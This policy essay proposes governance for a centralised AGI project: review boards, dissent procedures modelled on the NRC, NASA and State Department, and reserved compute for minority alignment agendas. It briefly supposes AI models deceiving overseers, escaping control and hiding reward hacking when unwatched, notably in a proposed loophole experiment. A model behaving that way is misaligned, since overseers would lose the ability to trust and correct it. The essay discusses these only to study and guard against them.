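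The reform was weaker than the committee had wanted. Zinder and colleagues had asked that anyone overriding the reviewers give a justification, but under the new system the staff considered the reviewers' advice and made the final decisions. The reform was also slow. Harold Amos, who led the monitoring, said in July 1975 that it was about two years too soon to judge the effects, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Staff Recommends Moving Cooperative Groups into DCT, Increase Funding, Switch Emphasis*. That would put a judgment about four years after the committee's appointment, which is as long as an entire short AGI project.

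The review also did not challenge the programme's central hypothesis. Zinder's committee thought it probable that viruses caused some human cancers, and it supported the institute's level of spending on the idea. In 1975 Moloney expected a cancer vaccine to reach clinical testing within three to four years. According to MIT News, the institute spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars over 15 years, and scientists never found a single viral cause of cancer, although the research had other significant results. The committee therefore opened the programme to more researchers but not to rival explanations. A portfolio board could easily do the same, for example by insisting that feedback-training contracts go to more teams. Its instructions should also require it to examine the assumptions those teams share.

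### The small pool of qualified people

The cancer case suggests barring anyone who takes the project's money, but in AI this might leave very few candidates. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a centralised project may already have absorbed many or even most of the AI companies' employees. Candidates also need more than general knowledge of AI. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests candidates including staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and of independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Even these are not entirely separate from the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned METR to evaluate their models.

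Hastings-Woodhouse would choose members for their understanding of catastrophic risk, which makes sense for a safety review. But the same survey found that people who knew the concepts also perceived the risks differently, so choosing members for that knowledge partly selects for their opinions. A portfolio review board chosen this way could end up with members who all learned to see the problem in the same way.

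Strict recusal rules can make this worse. If no interpretability researcher may vote on interpretability, only researchers who favour rival approaches and people who know little about it can decide. Conflict rules should therefore cover money and employment but not scientific views. A charter could bar anyone the project has paid in the past two years, and stop members from taking its money for two years after they leave. Members would have to be paid well in the meantime. Experts with a financial conflict could still give evidence without a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests recruiting people who test complex defence systems. They would know how to question a contractor's evidence, even if they knew little about alignment at first.

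### What the board may see

A board that sees only the work the project funds cannot tell what research is missing. Zinder's committee wanted reviewers to see every proposal and letter of interest and to learn what happened to each one. An AGI project's board would similarly need a record of every request for staff or computing power, including those the leadership refused. It would also need negative results, and drafts of the research plan while there was still time to change them.

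A legal right to information may not be enough to secure it. US law requires the Department of Energy to give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board prompt access to whatever the board considers necessary. The board says the department cooperated fully for most of three decades. But in a letter of 29 April 2026, the board listed 12 requests from its staff that officials had refused, delayed or only partly met (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board 2026). Some were for things the staff had received for years, such as an invitation to a regular safety call and access to databases at the Nevada nuclear site.

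According to the letter, senior officials claimed in a memorandum that the Secretary of Energy could deny the board access to anything outside its jurisdiction, and could decide the limits of that jurisdiction. The board replied that the law leaves that decision to the board. The Secretary may refuse only individuals who lack a security clearance or do not need the access for their duties. In its July report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) counted eight explicit refusals in six months and said that the Secretary had not answered the April letter. The board had been unable to carry out some reviews, including one of equipment that protects nuclear explosives from stray electrical energy. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that in November the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

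The department's reasons had some merit. The board's remit covers only defence nuclear facilities, and some of the meetings also dealt with other buildings. Officials may also speak more freely about an unfinished plan when no overseer is listening. But they withheld several items because these were "pre-decisional", and that exception would severely weaken a portfolio board. It would allow a plan to close an alignment team to be withheld until the day of the closure, when the team's researchers may already have no computing power and may be looking for other work.

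A charter should therefore give the board a right of access that covers drafts, and have someone outside the project settle disputes about the scope of that right within days. It could also attach a consequence to refusal, such as blocking a proposed closure if the chief scientist withholds the records on it.

### When it meets and what triggers a review

The cancer programme's new committees expected to meet at least four times a year and reviewed six to eight applications a day. At that pace, a portfolio board could examine a dozen alignment teams in two days each quarter. Over a four-year project it would meet 16 times, compared with four if it met annually. Meeting more often than quarterly would take up researchers' time and might put slower work at a disadvantage, because few research agendas produce much in a month.

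Scheduled meetings would miss sudden decisions, so certain events should trigger a review automatically. Hastings-Woodhouse does this for safety, with reports due every quarter, whenever a project scales up its effective computing power (which also counts improvements in algorithms) by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities. For the portfolio, suitable triggers would be a plan to close or merge a team, a large cut in a team's computing power, and the failure of an experiment that the leadership had called important. A rule based on total computing power would not work, because the total could grow while a minority agenda's part of it shrank.

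Members of a portfolio board should be able to open a review based on what researchers tell them, without first asking the chief scientist to agree that there is a problem. The nuclear safety board, for example, opened a formal investigation at the Pantex weapons plant after workers made allegations about the quality of safety components, and it found 19 opportunities for improvement.

### How far its findings should bind

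The nuclear bodies and the Manhattan Project show a wide range of powers.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project scientific panel (1945) | Advise the government's Interim Committee | Its four physicists were not full members of the committee, and their advice did not bind |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Demand information; issue recommendations that the Secretary must answer in writing | The Secretary can reject the recommendations |
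| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Set binding rules and decide disputes over licences | Its rules concern the safety of reactors and nuclear materials |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's Board | Approve or block larger training runs and certain uses of models | Its remit is technical safety, as far as possible |

If a board can only advise, its advice is easy to use selectively. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the Manhattan panel as partly a way to appease scientists who worried about using the bomb and about an arms race. The panel's consensus supported using the bomb against Japan, but many of the project's scientists disagreed and had to make their case in a separate report and a petition. A chief scientist could similarly cite four eminent advisers as representative of scientific opinion when most of the dissent came from scientists outside the board.

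A duty to respond is stronger, because a leader must give reasons that others can examine. The nuclear safety board also has to publish its recommendations, which makes them harder to ignore. In its most recent recommendation, in January 2024, the board pointed out that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had not analysed some transport accidents, such as a vehicle carrying radioactive material going off a steep cliff. But the duty works only while the recipient accepts it. After the department rejected a recommendation on tritium facilities at Savannah River, the board asked for annual progress reports instead, and in 2026 the department missed a reporting deadline without explanation.

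Binding decisions avoid that problem, and they suit a safety review. The NRC, for example, can require evidence that a reactor design would be expected to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody has a comparable number for how varied a research portfolio should be, so a board with full power over the portfolio would be exercising much the same judgement as the chief scientist. It could entrench its own paradigm while someone else took the blame for the results.

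It would be better to let the portfolio board suspend only a few kinds of decision but demand reasons for many. It could stop the closure, merger or severe cut of a team for two months while it investigated. If it found the whole portfolio too narrow, the chief scientist would have 30 days to change the plan or explain in writing why not, and failing to respond would count as accepting the finding. The project's governing board would decide any remaining dispute.

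The board also needs different voting rules for different decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse requires a supermajority before a model can pass a checkpoint. If that meant four votes out of five, two cautious members could stop a dangerous training run, which seems right when a mistake might be irreversible. But if the same rule applied to new research agendas, two members could keep out an unfamiliar idea. For the portfolio, it should be easy to keep an existing agenda going. Two of the five members could be enough to suspend a closure, but only once for each team, so that they couldn't prolong a failing agenda indefinitely.

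### Whether reviewers favour variety

All of this assumes that independent reviewers would protect unusual research. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues, 2016) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers ran a grant competition at a leading medical research university, in which 142 faculty members scored 150 randomly assigned proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Random assignment matters because reviewers usually get proposals that suit their interests, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reviewer from the quality of the idea.

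Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. An earlier version of the analysis estimated that each standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. This penalty is modest, but seven places can easily decide who gets funded. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, which complicates the case for matching reviewers to a programme's subject, as CFG would do. An interpretability specialist might notice more flaws in an interpretability plan than an outsider would, and score it lower.

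Other evidence is mixed. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examined real grant decisions at the National Institutes of Health and found that reviewers favoured work related to their own, but were also better at judging it. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy et al., 2022) found that 49 scientific journals were more likely to accept novel papers. Editors favoured novelty even after taking the reviewers' recommendations into account. A finished paper is easier to judge than a plan, so the grant experiment is probably the closer comparison for an AGI project. Still, the journal results suggest that someone with the final say can correct for cautious reviewers.

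Even unbiased reviewers can produce a narrow portfolio if they score each proposal separately. Suppose an AGI project can fund three teams. Three of the candidates work on feedback training, and each has a 50 percent chance of success, but all depend on the same assumption, so they succeed or fail together. Three others come from unrelated agendas, and each has a 40 percent chance. Reviewers who rank the teams one at a time will choose the three feedback-training teams, with a 50 percent chance that any succeed. Funding the three unrelated teams would give a 78 percent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.6³). Real agendas are neither perfectly linked nor fully independent, and nobody knows the probabilities, but the example shows why a portfolio board should compare whole sets of proposals and ask which proposals would fail for the same reason.

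### A rival laboratory as reviewer

A second laboratory was another source of criticism in the US nuclear weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Commission set it up at Livermore, California, in 1952, after the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence pressed for a competitor to Los Alamos. Teller thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, had opposed creating a second laboratory.

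The early results supported the advisers. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale thermonuclear device within weeks of Livermore's opening, and Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, fizzled. A review after the first year might well have closed Livermore, but later in the decade it designed a warhead small enough for the submarine-launched Polaris missile.

The two laboratories also came to review each other's weapons designs. These reviews became more important after the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, because designers could no longer settle disagreements by testing. Alignment researchers may face a similar difficulty, since they cannot safely test whether a very powerful system would escape control. Unlike a visiting committee, a rival laboratory has its own experts, computers and security clearances, a reason to look for mistakes, and the ability to build an alternative.

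Two rival laboratories that depend on each other's approval may, however, go easy on each other, or exaggerate faults when money is at stake. Livermore and Los Alamos also competed to build better weapons, not to decide whether the country needed them. A second laboratory in an AGI project could start a race inside the organisation that was meant to end one. A permanent rival team would cost less than a second laboratory. It would be large enough to reproduce the main team's key experiments, report to the review board, and have no models of its own to release.

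### Company committees and evaluators inside laboratories

AI companies already have safety bodies, but the powers of these bodies mostly concern finished models or the company as a whole. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the power to delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect some of its directors. A director could ask why the company had closed an alignment team, and Kolter's committee could demand better evidence before a release. But neither power includes deciding how to divide staff and chips between alignment methods.

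The companies' safety frameworks have a similar limit. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they require a company to inform an internal body or government, add protections or stop work if a model shows certain named dangerous capabilities. Because all of these steps are triggered by a model's capabilities, a company could follow its framework while funding only one approach to alignment.

Outside evaluators who worked inside a laboratory would learn more than a visiting committee. The nuclear safety board stations inspectors and other technical staff at five of the ten sites it oversees, and it publishes their observations every week. It has none stationed in Nevada, so its staff relied more heavily there on reports, schedules and databases, which officials could withhold. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the Board of an AGI project the same access to data centres, information and people as on-site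 contractors have.

Working inside the laboratory would not be enough for evaluators to judge its research direction. If their job was to test models for dangerous capabilities, they might work there for years without learning that the leadership had refused an interpretability team's request for computing power. To bring such refusals under review, at least one resident evaluator would need to see the allocation records, talk to researchers without a manager present and have the right to put a refused request on the portfolio board's agenda.

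## Protecting dissent about the research direction

A review board that meets four times a year will learn of many problems only if the project's researchers tell it. Those who work on the favoured alignment method every day may be the first to see it failing, but they risk their jobs by telling anyone. A charter can give them a formal channel for disagreement, of which there are two main kinds.

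A reporting channel lets staff tell leaders they disagree, but leaders have little duty to respond. A resolution channel requires someone to investigate the disagreement and give a reasoned decision. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that resolution channels exist mostly where disputes are technical. They take longer than reporting channels and demand more of leaders, but are much more likely to produce identifiable changes. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a resolution channel for staff of a US government AGI project who want to report safety risks. Disputes about research direction are harder to resolve because there may be no accident or broken rule to investigate.

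### The nuclear regulator's procedure, step by step

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as the most instructive example. In 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, the NRC created its Differing Professional Opinions process, which lets employees and contractors challenge an established technical, legal or policy position. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts.

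Under an NRC directive (2023), employees should normally try informal discussion first. If that fails, they submit a form that describes the agency's position, their own view, the likely consequences if the agency does not change course, and possible alternatives. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous can ask a manager to act as a surrogate by submitting the form and relaying messages. A programme manager screens the form and may bring the two sides together for a quick settlement.

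If an employee's disagreement cannot be settled, a panel reviews the case. The panel normally has three members, one of them from a list the employee provides, and none should have authority over the employee. It first agrees a short summary of the issues with the employee, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question for the one the employee raised. It then examines records, interviews people and writes a report. It should not consider the employee's motives or qualifications.

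The report is not binding. The head of the office that issued the disputed position normally makes the decision. Employees can appeal to the agency's most senior career official, or in some cases to the commissioners, but contractors cannot appeal. Employees must carry out the final decision even if they still disagree with it.

The procedure's main weakness is that the head of an office judges challenges to that office's own position. In 2017, after staff opposed approving requests from the owner of the Palo Verde nuclear plant, the head of reactor regulation made the final decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* adds that employees can nominate only one panel member, so their sympathisers will never have a majority. If an AGI project copied this procedure, the chief scientist would rule on complaints about their own research plan.

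The procedure has also been slow. The 2023 directive allowed 135 business days for an initial decision: 10 for screening, 10 for informal settlement, 10 to form a panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision itself. With another 15 days to file an appeal and 77 to decide it, a case could take 227 business days, or about ten and a half months. In March 2026 the NRC cut the target for an initial decision to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else, and the NRC uses a screening tool to match the effort to the issue's importance for safety.

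An AGI project would need to resolve disputes quickly, but the NRC had tested its new approach on only two non-concurrence cases, which took an average of 7.5 days. Nobody has yet shown that a panel can resolve a difficult technical dispute within 21 business days.

### Use, results and retaliation

Few people use the process. The NRC (2014) counted 28 submissions over about ten years, which had led to 24 decisions. Low use could mean that staff settle most disputes informally or that they are afraid to use the process. Harrison (2018) concluded in a review of the programme, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, that the number of cases does not measure success because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

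Some cases lead to changes. In 2019 an NRC employee lost a dispute about reactor fuel, appealed, and persuaded the agency to clarify its policies. Of nine people who had filed earlier cases and answered a survey, all told the NRC that managers had heard their views, seven thought the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award.

Other surveys were much less encouraging. In 2013 three quarters of respondents who had used the non-concurrence process said they had received worse performance ratings as a result, according to POGO. Many also felt excluded from work, and a quarter reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). In a 2016 survey of people who had submitted differing professional opinions, every respondent reported negative consequences,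 but the NRC withheld the number of respondents to protect their anonymity. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* treats the survey as strong evidence of a climate of fear, though it acknowledges that the survey may have had only one respondent.

Retaliation is difficult to prove. The inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower ratings after using the non-concurrence process, but could not show that using it was the reason. An internal study, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found about five reports of reprisal in three years, and that the share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015. Yet about a third believed that using the formal processes harmed careers, and about half did not know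 whether it did. A similar belief could keep researchers on an AGI project silent even if the project never punished anyone.

### The State Department, the Energy Department and NASA

The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War, is the best-known reporting channel. Employees send a message to the policy planning staff in the Secretary of State's office and usually get a reply within 60 days, though the reply need not address their argument. Joseph Cassidy, who used the channel to question US political strategy in Iraq, told the Project On Government Oversight that he did not recall any formal response. Much later, he heard that his memo had merit, but not enough to change the policy.

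In March 2025 diplomats and aid officials used the State Department's dissent channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the message prompted congressional inquiries, but the government went ahead anyway. The State Department (2026) still exempts such messages from its review of employees' statements. The exemption does not remove the fear of retaliation, however, and John Dinkelman, president of the diplomats' association, told Lawfare that this fear would "close people down".

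A reporting channel would still have some value in an AGI project, because it could give governments information that the chief scientist had filtered out. But it could not settle a dispute about whether an alignment method worked.

The Department of Energy has had a resolution channel since 2005. Contractors can use it and appeal to headquarters, which would matter in a project that hired AI companies to do the research. A manager needs a senior official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendations, so the panel has more influence than at the NRC. However, the channel covers only technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. An argument that the project should study interpretability instead of feedback training might not qualify.

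After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew, NASA created a broader process. It covers any substantive disagreement with a decision that an employee thinks is not in the agency's best interests. The two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. Managers usually hold off on the disputed decision, but they can go ahead if they accept responsibility for the risk. Appeals can go all the way to the head of NASA.

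NASA's dissent process has no fixed deadlines, and two cases took between four and seven months, according to POGO. NASA also has no central record of disagreements, so it is hard to tell whether staff at different centres have raised the same problem. An AGI project could copy NASA's joint document but should keep a central register.

### What the law protects

US whistleblower law protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, serious mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or a serious and specific danger to the public. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 excludes disagreements with lawful policy decisions from this protection unless they also reveal one of these problems.

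Protections for reporting wrongdoing or specific dangers leave out most disputes about research direction. A researcher who reports evidence that a model in use is deceiving its overseers could be disclosing a danger. But a researcher who argues that the project spends too much on feedback training is usually describing neither wrongdoing nor a specific danger, even if the researcher is right and the eventual harm would be greater.

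Using an official dissent channel may not solve the problem. The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, told POGO that it was "untested" whether the law covers using these channels. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress could name them in the law. Congress could also protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help when the danger is uncertain, but a researcher would still have to connect a neglected research agenda to a possible catastrophe.

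California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also focuses on danger. It covers employees of frontier AI developers whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report concerns with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reports monthly updates. The act does not clearly protect a researcher who merely thinks the company has chosen the wrong alignment method, and a state law might not bind a federal project.

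The EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. But the act does not require a developer to pursue more than one approach to alignment, so neglecting the others would not by itself be a breach. The act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, or exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a directed AGI project could fall under one of these exemptions. Founders would therefore need to write protection for scientific disagreement into the charter, and preferably into law.

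### The scientists' letters of 2025

In June 2025, more than 300 staff at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) backed the Bethesda Declaration, a protest against cancelled grants and political interference in research. The agency's head, Jay Bhattacharya, responded that respectful dissent in science was productive, and later met some of the signatories. In November, however, NIH put Jenna Norton, one of the organisers, on leave.

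The Environmental Protection Agency reacted more harshly to a similar letter. Within days it put about 140 employees on leave for signing it, accusing them of undermining the administration's agenda, and later dismissed several. When 149 employees of the National Science Foundation wrote to Congress in July, all but one withheld their names.

Much of this dispute was about which research the government should fund, and an AGI project should expect the same kind of disagreement. The signatories' safety depended largely on how their agency's leaders felt about dissent, and a leader who tolerated it in June could be less tolerant by November. A charter should let an outside body decide whether the project may punish someone for dissent.

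### Sincere and assigned critics

A project might try to avoid these conflicts by assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the leadership's plan. Psychologists have compared this role with sincere dissent.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that faced a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been asked to play devil's advocate. It tested three versions of the role, in which the group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the argument, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's view. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the assigned advocate. One explanation is that people find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know someone was assigned to make it.

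Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in *Productive conflict in group decision making*. They asked each person to choose an option alone, then formed groups of three in which either everyone had made the same choice or someone had chosen differently. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Sincere disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to keep groups from favouring information that supported what they already believed.

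Assigned critics can still be useful. In *Group approaches for improving strategic decision making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups of business students made better recommendations with a devil's advocate than when they sought consensus. If everyone in an AGI project favours the same method, an assigned critic is better than none.

These experiments used short tasks with little at stake, whereas an alignment researcher may defend an unpopular view for years and lose a career over it. They also did not test whether dissent improves a research programme. Still, they suggest that a project should keep some researchers who believe in rival approaches, rather than rely on a team whose job is to criticise.

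### Dissent inside AI companies

AI companies have also made it costly for staff to speak out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the restriction.

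Such agreements could hide entrenchment by silencing the people who often know most about it, those who leave after losing an argument about research direction. When Jan Leike, co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned that month, he said he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities. If every departing researcher had to stay silent, outsiders would see only the consensus among those who remained.

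In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They did not propose a procedure for settling scientific disputes.

By 2026 many more staff were willing to speak out. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

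These disputes concern the speed of development and the release of models more than the choice of alignment methods. Like the neuroscientists' open letter, they also depend on having many supporters, which a small alignment agenda lacks. Its supporters need a procedure for getting evidence considered, however few people present it.

### A model procedure with a test

An AGI project could combine the NRC's panel, the Energy Department's limit on overruling a panel, and NASA's joint document. It should also give the panel computing power, because a dissenter without any may be unable to produce the evidence to persuade the others. A review board could suspend the closure of a team for two months, and the following schedule, in calendar days, would finish within that time.

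| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | A researcher submits a claim, in person or through an anonymous representative |
| Day 5 | An officer outside the chief scientist's line of command accepts the claim or explains the refusal; a panel of three forms |
| Day 10 | Both sides agree on what they dispute; the panel approves a test if one is feasible |
| Day 40 | The test ends |
| Day 47 | The panel gives a reasoned finding |
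| Day 54 | The chief scientist accepts the finding or explains in writing why not |
| Day 60 | The review board closes the case or sends it to the project's governing board with a recommendation |

The researcher and the chief scientist would each choose one panel member, and the review board would choose the chair. Anyone whose claim the officer refused could ask the review board to reconsider. The officer could also try to settle the dispute informally, much like the ombudsman Harrison recommended for the NRC.

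Suppose a researcher believes that feedback training teaches larger models to hide reward hacking rather than stop it. The panel could approve training three models of different sizes on tasks with deliberate loopholes, then measure how often each model exploits them when nobody appears to be watching. Before the test, the researcher might predict that the rate will rise with model size, and the chief scientist might predict that it will fall. Writing down these predictions would make it harder for either side to reinterpret the result.

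If the models were too small to settle the question, the panel should record it as unresolved rather than count the result against the researcher. For disagreements that could not be tested in 30 days, the panel would judge the existing evidence and specify what further results could change its mind.

The representative would work for the review board, know the researcher's identity and pass on the panel's questions. The representative should also rewrite the claim, because colleagues might recognise the researcher's writing style. Colleagues could still guess the researcher's identity if only three people had seen the disputed result. The NRC likewise warns that a surrogate cannot always protect someone's identity. The panel should know that a real colleague holds the view, or it may treat the representative as just another devil's advocate.

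The charter should therefore protect researchers even if others identify them. For two years after a researcher makes a claim, the project could need the review board's approval to dismiss or demote them, or to cut their computing power. Leaders would have to show that they would have done the same without the claim. The NRC's inspector general found lower ratings but could not prove why managers had given them, a problem this requirement would ease.

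### Preventing obstruction

A procedure like this could slow the project. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced nuclear energy, called for faster decisions on differing professional opinions and ways to end some cases early. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many disputes mattered little for safety. He also said that staff used the two formal processes about ten times a year or less, while the agency made thousands of decisions. Past delays came partly from giving panel members this work on top of their normal jobs, and a project can avoid doing that.

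The NRC's low numbers may not carry over to an AGI project, however, because NRC staff fear for their careers and the agency does not offer them computing power. In an AGI project, a researcher whose request for computing power had failed might submit a claim just to get some. The panel should therefore provide only enough for a test that could distinguish between the two positions, not for the researcher's whole agenda. The charter could limit each test to 0.1 percent of the project's annual computing power and all tests together to 1 percent, enough for ten tests of the maximum size. If there were too many, the review board could choose the most important.

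Each researcher could have one open claim at a time and would need new evidence to repeat a rejected one. Harrison found broad agreement at the NRC that it should match the effort spent on each issue to the issue's importance, rather than make its dissent processes harder to enter. That is a better way to limit the workload than asking the officer to guess who is sincere, since a researcher with selfish motives may still be right.

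Most claims should not stop work. The chief scientist could continue with the disputed plan while the panel investigated, except for any closure, merger or severe cut that the review board had suspended because it would be hard to reverse. An immediate danger needs a separate emergency procedure. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, but require a senior person's approval for a pause of more than an hour. She acknowledges that someone could use safety concerns as cover for sabotage, and the approval requirement limits the damage. Researchers should not be able to use this emergency power merely because they think the project has chosen the wrong alignment method.

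## Reserving money and computing power for minority research agendas

A dissent panel can give a researcher enough computing power for one test. If the test exposes a fault in the favoured alignment method, the project still needs another method, and developing one takes a team, chips and perhaps years of disappointing results. A reserved share of the project's money and computing power, which the chief scientist cannot redirect, would support that work. The reserve would leave less for the most promising agenda, and much of the argument for accepting this tradeoff comes from mathematical models of how scientific communities learn.

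### How bad luck can end the testing of a better method

The models are based on a problem in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that pay out at different rates. Playing the machine that looks better earns money now, while playing the other gives information that may earn more later. In a two-armed bandit model of science, the machines are rival methods and each play is an experiment.

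*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, gives the example of four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, comparing a new treatment with an established one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, respectively. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only C and D test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D each get a discouraging result that has a 40 percent probability if the new treatment is better and 60 percent if it is worse.

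Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds. Together, the two results lower even D's confidence from 66 to 46 percent. All four doctors now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again. Further work on the old treatment cannot correct the mistake, because doctors already know how well it works. The chance of both unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

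None of the four reasoned badly. But if D had not heard about C's result, D would still have favoured the new treatment, with about 56 percent confidence, and would have tested it again. Zollman also simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. When scientists saw only their own results and those of two neighbours, the group settled on the better method more often than when everyone saw all the results, because a run of bad luck misled fewer people. The group also took much longer to settle, because good results spread more slowly as well.

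A directed AGI project could make the same mistake more easily, because one person's belief can decide what everyone tests, whereas Zollman's researchers start with different beliefs and act on them. A chief scientist who thought interpretability had a 49 percent chance of being better than feedback training, and who funded only the approach more likely to be better, would give interpretability nothing.

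The community needs transient diversity, a period in which it keeps testing rival approaches before it settles on one. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, reviewed ways to create it in such models. Several are unattractive as policy, such as stubbornness, confirmation bias, distrust between groups and ignoring some scientists' testimony. They judged three others promising: using funding bodies to coordinate research, requiring companies to share their findings, and promoting work by scholars whom their colleagues tend to overlook. Of these tools, a project's charter can control funding most directly.

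### Why scientists explore too little

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, used simulations to challenge the idea that science works best when institutions leave scientists alone. Exploration is a public good, because everyone can use the result while whoever tries the unpopular method bears the risk of failure. Each scientist would therefore rather let someone else do it. The simulations suggest that actively encouraging unpopular and risky research would improve the outcome in some situations.

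This argument applies only partly to a directed project. Its leader can weigh the resources exploration takes against its benefit to the whole project, which an individual scientist has little reason to do. But the leader still judges that benefit by their own beliefs about which agenda will work. A leader with a short term of office also has less reason to fund exploration, because the results would mostly help a successor.

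Scientists in the model usually choose the method with the best record so far, but try the other with a fixed probability. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reports that limiting communication helped the group when scientists explored 5 percent of the time, but full communication was better when they explored 35 percent of the time. A project whose charter guarantees exploration through a reserve therefore has less reason to keep its teams from seeing each other's results.

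Separating teams for a short time can still be useful when they are checking the same finding. Wu and O'Connor cite the Event Horizon Telescope, whose four imaging teams worked in isolation with different methods before they compared their pictures of a black hole. Alignment teams could do the same when they look for a hidden loyalty in one model, and then pool their results.

### When variety is worth the cost

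The original simulations made the choice between methods very hard, because the better one succeeded 50.1 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues tried larger gaps. With six scientists who each made 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of limited communication fell to about 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and to almost nothing at 53 percent. With 100 scientists and the original gap, full communication led to the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent for limited communication, but it took an average of 20 rounds, while limited communication took 1,977.

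These results weaken the simplest argument for variety. Where two methods differ by a tenth of a percentage point, choosing the wrong one hardly matters, and where they differ a lot, the simulated scientists usually find out. However, they find out because they have plenty of data and because they start with random beliefs, which means somebody normally tests each method. Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited communication helped more when each scientist collected less data. An AGI project might run only a few alignment experiments a year on its largest models, under a leader who had chosen a method before the first one. Such a project could miss even a large difference between methods.

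Rosenstock and colleagues considered the benefit of transient diversity one of the few results that held across different versions of the model. They objected mainly to creating that diversity by withholding information, and preferred to change the rule that scientists only test what they already think best. Reserving a share of money and computing power for minority agendas also changes that rule.

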